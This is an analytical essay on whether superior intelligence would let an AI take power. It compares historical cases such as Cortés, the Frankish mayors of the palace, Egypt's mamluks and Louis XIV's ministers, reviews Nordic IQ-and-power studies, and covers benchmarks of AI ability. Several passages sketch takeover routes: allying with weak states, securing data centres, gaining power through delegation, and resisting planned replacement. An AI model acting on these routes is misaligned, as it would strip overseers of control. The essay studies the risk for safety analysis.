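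Tlaxcala's leaders were experienced politicians, and they gave Cortés the army he lacked because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs. The objection that rulers would guard their power doesn't account for such alliances. An AI might find similar partners, such as the weak states in a scenario imagined by Lukas Gloor. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

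The role of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed many Aztecs, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guesses that Cortés would have had at least a 10 per cent chance of success without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. He based this wide range on William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, and Dyck's essay is about escaping Prescott's influence. Kokotajlo has read other histories too, and says his overall view has not changed.

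*Why Did Europe Conquer the World* points out that disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people in South Asia were not vulnerable to European diseases in the same way. But Afonso captured ports rather than empires, and Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) note that Europeans did not bring down the Mughal empire in India as Pizarro had brought down the Incas. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. On this reading, the Portuguese did well partly because they avoided fighting those states.

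The historian Camilla Townsend gives more weight to technology. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she rejects the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never made that claim in his letters, and it became popular only decades later. She thinks that the Spaniards won because they had steel, horses, ships and printing, and that the Aztecs quickly understood this. She traces this advantage to agriculture. People in Eurasia had suitable crops earlier, so they settled earlier and had longer to develop technology. Her explanation doesn't depend on the Spaniards having been more intelligent.

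Historians disagree about which weapons mattered. Restall credits the long steel sword more than guns or horses, but according to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* in Times Higher Education, he underrates other Spanish arms. Kokotajlo ranks horses first, and says the small ships Cortés had built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been essential.

None of these explanations involves a difference in intelligence. The conquests are poor evidence that the more intelligent side wins, since neither side was more intelligent. But they do count against the idea that a small newcomer can't defeat an established power. If AI gave itself or its user better weapons and information than anyone else had, either could have the Spaniards' advantages, whether or not we called the AI intelligent.

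People fighting an AI would have a large advantage that the Aztecs lacked against Cortés, because they could reach its data centres. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, where his ships, horses and reinforcements came from. An AI would therefore have to protect its data centres before it could fight as Cortés did.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also considers colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome he can foresee, though he worries mainly about the people who control AI. He adds the example of the samurai, Japan's warrior class. In the nineteenth century, these expert swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. Most of the leaders who then abolished the samurai's privileges were samurai themselves, who feared that Japan would otherwise fall under foreign control. Members of a ruling class can therefore knowingly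 dismantle its power when the alternative looks worse, as in the example of two states deciding whether to delegate to AI. However, those leaders benefited from the change, and less influential samurai lost the most.

### The mayors of the palace

Unlike the conquerors, an AI that a government had installed would already be inside it. The nearest precedent is a servant who gradually takes over the work of ruling.

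The Merovingian dynasty had ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, since the fifth century. The head of the royal household, called the mayor of the palace, managed the king's estates and controlled access to him. When King Dagobert I died in 639, he left two young sons, and mayors governed on their behalf. More child kings followed. The mayors handed out land and offices, so ambitious nobles looked to them for rewards. In 687 one mayor, Pippin of Herstal, defeated his rivals in battle and became the most powerful man in the kingdom. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel didn't appoint another, and he ruled without one until his own death in 741.

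Charles's sons found it useful to have a king again and put Childeric III on the throne. In 751 one of them, Pippin the Short, sent envoys to ask the pope whether a man with no power should have the title of king. The pope answered that the man with the power should have it. Pippin became king and sent Childeric to a monastery.

The Merovingian kings delegated tasks that a child or a weak king could not perform, and the mayors of the palace kept control of those tasks. No king ever decided to hand over the kingdom. Butler and Joy feared something close to this from machines. The precedent weakens the objection that rulers would never let power go, because it shows that rulers can lose power without agreeing to give it up.

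But the mayors' power did not let them simply take the throne. In the middle of the seventh century, a mayor named Grimoald had his own son made king, and the attempt ended with Grimoald's execution. His family waited about a century before trying again, and then it sought the pope's approval first. This supports Patel's view that authority depends on what people accept as legitimate. Yet the need for legitimacy protected the kings only in part, because the family governed without the title for much of that century. An AI that wanted results and didn't care about rank might never need formal authority.

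The best-known account of the powerless kings comes from Einhard, who served Pippin's son Charlemagne and had good reason to make the old dynasty look useless. Court records suggest the decline was less complete than he claimed. Childebert III, who died in 711, ruled against the mayor's sons in disputes over property and tolls. So the kings probably lost power unevenly, and a strong adult king might have recovered some of it.

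### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Egypt's sultans lost power much faster. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240, did not trust his free soldiers, who had families and factions of their own. He bought large numbers of young Turkish slaves from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to him. He quartered his best regiment on an island in the Nile.

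The mamluks served al-Salih well, but their loyalty did not pass to his son. Al-Salih died in 1249, during a French invasion that the mamluks helped to defeat a few months later. His son Turanshah, the new sultan, began to promote his own followers over them, and in May 1250 they killed him. One of their commanders, Aybak, soon became sultan. For a few years, a child from the old dynasty shared the title with him, while the mamluks made the decisions. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

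Al-Salih tried to solve the problem Egorov and Sonin describe, in which a ruler can't trust capable subordinates, by choosing servants with no outside ties. A dictator might trust an AI because it lacks such ties too. Al-Salih's approach worked while he lived, but the mamluks turned on his son when the son threatened to replace them, much as an AI with its own goals might resist people who planned to replace it.

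The comparison is weaker on the means of taking power. The mamluks held the weapons and could kill a sultan themselves. An AI that only drafts letters and analyses budgets has no similar way to use force, so the case is most relevant to governments that give AI control of drones, guards or police.

### Louis XIV and his ministers

Many rulers have employed very capable servants and stayed in charge. When Cardinal Mazarin, who had governed France as chief minister, died in 1661, the 22-year-old Louis XIV announced that he would not replace him and told his officials to sign nothing without his order. Six months later, Louis arrested Nicolas Fouquet, the superintendent of finances, who had grown enormously rich, built up a network of supporters and fortified an island off Brittany. Louis abolished Fouquet's post and kept him in prison for the rest of his life.

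Louis then divided the work of government among several ministers, whose families competed for his favour. He kept his relatives and the greatest nobles out of his inner council. His ministers came from lower-ranking families, and he could take away most of their power. The ablest, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, came from a merchant family and had collected much of the evidence against Fouquet. Louis met his ministers almost daily and remained in control until he died in 1715, though he still needed the cooperation of nobles and officials in the provinces.

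Several of Louis's methods have counterparts in proposals for controlling AI. People could divide work among different systems, use one to check another, and keep each one easy to replace. Those measures worked for Louis because his ministers were real rivals, which copies of one AI might not be. Louis also had two advantages that a ruler supervising AI would lack: he could follow most of what his ministers told him, and they worked no faster than he did.

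His success also depended on his diligence. The Merovingian kings had much the same formal authority over their mayors, but a child on the throne could not use it. A state that relies on close supervision of AI needs every future leader to keep it up, including those who are lazy or take office in a crisis.

### Few cases, and only human rivals

These precedents are a biased selection. People remember the Spaniards who conquered empires, but Kokotajlo says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In a small test of his idea, he predicted that he would find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro from the same period, and he found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. But he was looking for successes, so the test does not show how often such attempts fail.

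The same is true of servants. There have been many thousands of chief ministers and palace commanders, so if only one in a thousand had overthrown a ruler, there would still be enough examples to fill a book. The cases show that such takeovers can happen, and how, but they don't give a useful estimate of how likely one is.

In both the conquests and the palace coups, the two sides were human, with similar minds that worked at similar speeds, so these cases can't show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do. Only the comparison with other species involves a gap of that kind, and there is only one such case. Unlike an AI, a human servant could also die of old age and leave heirs to fight over the office. When Pippin of Herstal died in 714, his family nearly lost its position, and Charles Martel had to fight a civil war to win it back. But Charles could lead an army, own land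 and marry his children into noble families, while an AI would have to find people willing to do such things for it.

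## Studies of whether more intelligent people hold more power

Statistics on whole populations avoid the selection bias of historical examples. For decades, Sweden and Finland tested most of their young men for military service, and researchers have since matched the scores with the men's later careers. This lets them compare men who reached high positions with all those who did not.

The Swedish army measured cognitive ability with a written test of problems about words, numbers, shapes and machines. Most men took it at 18, before university could affect their results. The army scored it from 1 to 9, giving a 5 to the middle fifth of men and a 9 to the top 4 per cent. Each point equals about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. A standard deviation is 15 points on the IQ scale, so a man one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115 and outscores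 about 84 per cent of people.

### Politicians

Some economists expected politics to attract the less able, because able people would have to give up better careers to enter it. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) checked this against records of more than 200,000 people who stood for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. They had intelligence test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. The average Swedish man scored 5.1. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 (an IQ of about 110) and members of parliament 6.7 (about 113).

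LeCun argued that the smartest people often don't want to rule. If so, comparing rulers with everyone else could hide a real effect of ability, because people who never compete for power can't win it. Comparing candidates with each other partly removes this problem, because all of them had chosen to stand, though some may only have been filling up a list. Candidates with higher scores got further. Swedes vote mainly for party lists, so party colleagues largely decided how far each candidate got.

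Privileged families might have given these politicians both good test scores and useful connections. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared elected politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The councillors' fathers also had much the same spread of incomes as other Swedes.

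Members of several professions nevertheless scored higher than the politicians who made their laws. The table gives average scores for men in 2011, so the figures for politicians differ a little from those above. For the leadership score, a psychologist interviewed men who had scored average or above on the cognitive test, and judged traits such as persistence, initiative and tolerance of stress.

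| | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world seems to apply to Swedish economists too. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that academics are clever but lack leadership. But the psychologists who rated leadership had seen each man's cognitive score before interviewing him, so the two scores are not fully independent. Most doctors and economists have also never tried to become ministers, so scoring higher than ministers doesn't show that they would have failed.

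### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5 per cent. About 220,000 of the men scored at least as well as the median large-company chief executive, and very few of them ever ran a large company.

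The interview score was the best predictor of who would become a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. This is evidence against Patel's suspicion that height matters more than cognitive ability, though few Swedish companies give their chief executives extreme power.

The median large-company boss was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of all three traits. But for every large-company boss, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination than that median and did not reach such a post during the study. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of these bosses' extra pay. Adams and colleagues conclude that the right mix of traits may be necessary for reaching the top but is not sufficient.

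Chief executives who came from a company's founding family but were not founders themselves had lower scores. Adams and colleagues suggest that these firms choose from a small pool of relatives, or that connections and early business experience make up for the lower scores. Either explanation supports Grace's view that social position can partly substitute for intelligence.

Several of the traits that the psychologists looked for contribute to goal-achieving ability in the broad sense, though none of them is cognitive ability in the narrow sense. An AI that did extremely well on tests but gave up easily would lack much of what got these men promoted.

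### Whether ability still matters at the very top

A ruler's position is far more exceptional than a councillor's, so it matters whether the link between ability and position continues at the extremes. Researchers have tested this with earnings, which are easier to rank than power. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among doctors, lawyers, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

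The researchers said that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top, and cautioned that they had studied only men in Sweden (University of Amsterdam, 2023). In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish records. The curves for the two countries were very similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve went flat and the Finnish one became steeper.

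Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to study more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They again found the steepest rise at the top, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Almost none of the men with the lowest scores were in the top 1 per cent of earners, though some men with high scores earned very little. This is relevant to a question from a reader of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Low ability seems to keep people out of top positions more reliably than high ability helps them reach one.

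Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. In an early note, Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. The results differ less than one would expect from the debate about them, since in all three countries the top 1 per cent of earners scored, on average, roughly one standard deviation above ordinary men.

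Even if the very highest-paid men in Sweden are not the cleverest, extra ability may still keep raising earnings there. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* (2021) reviews two other analyses of Swedish army data, and both suggest that the link between ability and earnings is fairly stable across the range.

Earnings are only a rough guide to power, however. In 2011 the heads of large Swedish firms earned more than twice as much as members of parliament, who could change the laws those firms had to obey.

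### Leaders who seem too clever

High intelligence might even make it harder to lead. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of this in 1985. People can follow a leader who is somewhat cleverer than they are, but not one who is far above them. People cleverer than the leader may criticise or replace the leader. Suppose that the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and that Φ(z) is the proportion of the group who score below the leader. If people can follow someone up to one standard deviation above them, the leader's influence is the proportion who can follow minus the proportion who might challenge:

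[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

A leader half a standard deviation above the group's average in intelligence has 38 per cent of the group as followers and 31 per cent as possible challengers, a difference of 7 percentage points. The difference peaks at 19 points when the leader is 1.2 standard deviations above average. At two standard deviations it falls to 11 points because few people can follow the leader, even though hardly anyone can challenge them.

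*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly in multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each manager, and 171 of the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. The theory predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124. They peaked at about 120 and fell at higher IQs.

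The evidence that ratings fall at high IQs is thin. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about ten of the 171 managers had IQs near 130 or above. The ratings also record how colleagues saw the managers, not what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues say that their results do not show that high intelligence is unimportant for leaders, and they expect ratings to peak at a much higher IQ for chief executives.

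The theory also assumes that a very clever leader can't simplify a message without seeming condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. An AI that talked to people separately could simplify its message to suit each one. Simonton's simplest model would then apply, in which more intelligence always brings more influence, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

Ability may matter more for using power than for winning it. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, reports that estimates of US presidents' IQs, based largely on accounts of their early lives, correlate at 0.31 to 0.34 with experts' ratings of their performance. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one.) A broader trait that includes curiosity, inventiveness and wide interests correlates at 0.56. The raters who scored this trait did not know which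 president they were reading about, but the biographers who wrote the source material did, and may have seen successful presidents as more brilliant. Antonakis and colleagues add that the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. If people delegated authority to an AI, it would not have to win an election, so its skill at using power would matter more.

### Why the powerful are seldom geniuses

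Critics often point out that powerful people are not exceptionally intelligent. This is what we should expect even if intelligence really does help people gain power. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (2023) reports that analyses pooling many studies put the correlation between intelligence and leadership at around 0.2. Suppose, a little more generously, that ability and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. Someone with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. To find that person's expected ability, we multiply by the correlation:

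0.3 × 4.75 ≈ 1.4

People with that much power therefore have an average IQ of about 121. Individuals vary widely, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, times that of the general population. About one in 15 of these people would be less intelligent than the average person, and only one in 20 would have an IQ above 145.

A person with one-in-a-million ability should on average be only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in power, ahead of about 92 per cent of people. But this person's chance of holding one-in-a-million power is about 1 in 4,000, more than 200 times the chance for someone picked at random.

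The same method gives a rough estimate of the correlation between ability and power in Sweden, which has 349 members of parliament and about 7 million adults. If the members were the country's 349 most powerful adults, they would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in power. The men among them averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Treating the members as the most powerful adults is crude, because many mayors and company heads have more power than an ordinary member of parliament.

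Power is also much more concentrated than a bell curve allows, so the scale in this example can only rank people by power. The example also assumes that the relationship stays linear at the extremes, and the Swedish and Finnish results on earnings conflict on whether it does.

### Clever nations

Patel's comparison of nations comes from Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average IQ matters far more than an individual's own. A stronger correlation between IQ and income among nations than among individuals would not be enough to show this. Suppose that a person's income depends only on their own ability and on luck, and that ability and income have a correlation of 0.3. In a country of a million people, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so differences in average income between countries come almost entirely from ability. The correlation between national averages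 would be close to 1, although nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. Jones instead needs to show that a point of national IQ goes with more extra income than a point of individual IQ, and he argues that the difference is large.

The national scores are too unreliable to settle the question. Many come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and guessed the scores of others from those of neighbouring countries. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores. International school tests use better samples, but they partly measure school quality.

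If Jones is right despite these problems, statistics on individuals understate both what a large group of cooperating AIs could achieve and how much the people around those AIs might gain.

### A narrow range of minds

Everyone in these studies had one body, needed sleep, thought at roughly human speed and could not make copies of themselves. Grace's chess ratings suggest that people differ widely in some skills, but even the most intelligent person in the Swedish records had to gain power by the same slow means as everyone else.

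These results can't be used to predict how much power a far more intelligent AI would have, because hardly anyone in the data is more than three or four standard deviations above average in ability. Suppose an AI were 20 standard deviations above the human average. If a correlation of 0.3 held that far, the AI's expected power would be six standard deviations above average, which would put it among the eight or so most powerful people on Earth. If the Swedish plateau continued instead, its extra ability would bring it no more than a good salary.

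The men in the Swedish records could own property and stand for parliament regardless of their test scores. An AI can do neither in its own name, so the modest advantage that ability gave those men might not carry over to an AI.

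## Measuring the gap between human and machine intelligence

Placing an AI 20 standard deviations above the average person assumes that people and machines belong on one scale. The best-known such scale is a line that Yudkowsky used to draw in lectures and describes in *My Childhood Role Model* on Read the Sequences. He writes that in everyday life we picture a line running from the village idiot to Albert Einstein. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee. The village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, far above the chimpanzee, and the line continues a long way beyond them. Bostrom repeated the comparison in *Superintelligence*.

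Yudkowsky argues that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences. He says a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

If he is right, AI might take decades to reach the level of the least intelligent human and then pass Einstein within days. Rulers would have almost no time to get used to machines of human ability before they had to deal with far more intelligent ones.

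The claim that intelligence can go well beyond Einstein's needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky points out that evolution shaped the brain for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat. People need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so it would be surprising if such a brain were close to the best possible. There could be much room above Einstein even if AI took a century to get from the village idiot's level to his.

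When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein should be "way off on the right". The diagram's line has no units, so nobody could settle the disagreement by measuring.

### How widely people differ

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looks at what people can do instead of how their brains are built, and finds a wide range. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst, who were also the largest group. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Both groups had chosen science or mathematics, so the range in the whole population must be wider. But practice and motivation probably explain some of this range.

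Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains how nearly identical brains could differ so much. She imagines a yard full of identical-looking rocket cars. Some can do several hundred miles an hour, while others barely crawl because something in them is broken. A mechanic might fix a slow car in an afternoon by mending its fuel tank, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. But someone building a car from scratch can't conclude, when it reaches two miles an hour, that it will soon go several hundred.

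Harmful mutations may impair brains as the broken fuel tank impairs the car. Each generation adds some and natural selection removes some, so human ability would keep varying even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, and that AI passed the level of dead people years ago without quickly reaching the level of living ones.

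Her argument shows that fast AI progress doesn't follow from similar brains, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. AI Impacts accepts that the spread of human ability is little evidence for either fast or slow AI development.

The history of games is more direct evidence. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from weak club player to world champion. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat one of the best players until 1994. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the range of human skill. MIRI's example, in which Go programs overtook all the professionals within a year, covers only the last part of that progress.

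Most of these cases are board games, and people wrote much of the older programs' knowledge by hand. Systems that learn from large amounts of data may cross the range faster.

In 2017, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's picture with this history in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. He considered the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. These scores can support either picture, depending on whether we compare them by ratio or by difference. The chimpanzee score is five times the mouse score, and the human score is three times the chimpanzee score, so the larger step by ratio is from mouse to chimpanzee. By difference, the steps are 2 and 5, so the larger one is from chimpanzee to human.

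Alexander prefers the explanation that humans are so far beyond other animals that there is room for enormous differences among people. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project reached the chimpanzee's level after five years and continued at the same four points a year, it would take another seven and a half years to reach the village idiot's level, and more than 37 years after that to reach Einstein's.

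This would give people decades to adjust. But Alexander thought intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, because evolution produced the whole difference between chimpanzees and humans in a short time. Similarly, engineers who have built one hydrogen bomb can make a larger one by adding hydrogen. He admitted that AI was not progressing that way at the time. Culture may also account for much of the difference between humans and apes, in which case evolution produced less of it.

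### What a chess rating measures

In chess, the gap between two players does have a unit. The rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo turns a difference in ratings into a prediction. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is one half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at a gap of 800.

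After each game, a player's rating changes by a multiple, commonly 20, of the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A favourite with a 400-point lead has a predicted score of 0.91, so it gains 20 × (1 − 0.91), or about 2 points, for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. After many games, the ratings settle at values where the predictions are right on average.

AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. By the formula, the beginner could expect about one point from 100,000 games against the champion. The programs climbed from 1,300 to 2,800 over forty years, or about 37.5 points a year. At that rate, a program evenly matched with a player would need almost 11 years to reach an expected score of 0.91 against that player.

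Nobody can calculate a rating like this for politics. Chess players play thousands of games from almost equal starting positions, under rules they can't change, and everyone agrees who won. Two politicians may face each other only once, with different parties, budgets and luck, and the winner may rewrite the rules. Ratings also assume that if Anna usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Carla, then Anna will beat Carla even more reliably. In an election, Carla may beat Anna by appealing to Anna's voters.

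There may also be a limit to what skill can achieve in politics. Suppose that the state of the economy decides half of all elections, whatever the campaigns do, and favours each side equally often. A perfect strategist would win half of those elections and all of the others, or 75 per cent in total. That corresponds to a lead of 191 points, which no increase in intelligence could raise. Narayanan and Kapoor have something like this in mind when they say that people are already close to the limit in some areas.

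A small lead can still decide a long struggle. If the strategist fought 11 such elections and luck in one did not affect the next, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of winning most of them. A limit on skill protects people much better when they can lose once and recover than when each defeat makes the next more likely.

### Strange intelligence

Chess ratings compare players at one activity, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single number can compare minds across everything they do. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the goals a mind can achieve in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, a mind can do well with some and very badly with others, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count.

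Whether an AI ranks as more intelligent than a person can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose a person scores 60 in mathematics and 60 in negotiation, while an AI scores 95 and 40. If mathematics makes up half of the total, the AI scores higher, by 67.5 to 60. If it makes up a quarter, the person scores higher, by 60 to 53.75. The AI ranks as "more intelligent" whenever mathematics counts for more than about 36 per cent of the total, and no experiment could determine the right percentage.

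Among people, someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others, which is why an IQ score is informative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this may not hold for machines. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI mixes superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who fears that superhuman AI could catch us off guard if we don't expect it until an AI acts just like a person.

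Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a change, yet a program that had labelled it correctly then badly mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which don't make us doubt human intelligence. A single result, whether an absurd mistake or an excellent score such as a high IQ, is therefore not enough to judge an AI's broader ability.

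Alexander had considered a similar idea. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He still found it odd that such mixtures of strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out within the human range. A reader offered a possible explanation, that we only hold contests between people and computers when both have a chance, and so never race a person against a spreadsheet.

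Superintelligence can still be a meaningful idea without a single scale of intelligence. If an AI beat the person in both mathematics and negotiation, it would score higher overall however the two were weighted. A superintelligence would likewise come first under almost any reasonable weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that such an AI is unlikely to emerge, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds are built differently from machines. Even if they are right, those advantages may have little to do with who holds power.

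### Puzzles, freelance work and open problems

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and the test measures both whether they succeed and how few actions they need. People can solve all the games, but the leading models at first scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

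By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem about networks, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on these games. The test setup caused part of this weakness, so the result is a less clear case of strange intelligence than it seems. According to The Decoder, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup.

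ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard one, every model uses the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the model uses memory features that its developer designed. The table gives scores in per cent from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
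|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | about 80 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup and lower in the other. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup also ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on its reasoning effort setting. An AI's ability depends partly on the software and computing power around it, which its owners can change without training a new model.

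ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for comparison and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels. AI had gone from almost nothing to better than an ordinary person in about six months, much closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to the history of chess. But it had passed the median player, not the best, and a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent can't show how far a model has surpassed people.

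Models that score similarly on one test can also score very differently on another. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, both score 96.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles. They score 83.9 and 81.7 per cent respectively on the second version, but 72.4 and 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the setup, but anyone judging by the older tests alone would have thought the two models almost equal.

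Mathematics is the clearest case of AI surpassing the best humans. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) did better than 89 per cent of people on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, according to an editor's note to Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

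AI therefore took less than four years to go from the level of a good school-leaver to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. This is about a tenth of the time chess took, but much longer than the few days a literal reading of Yudkowsky's scale suggests.

The Navier–Stokes result also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the agents' intelligence from the effect of their number. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That makes 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. A large team of merely excellent mathematicians might also achieve a lot with 440 years of combined work, so we can't infer from the proof how clever each agent was.

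AI has made less progress with ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose very quickly, but the best model still did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

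The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

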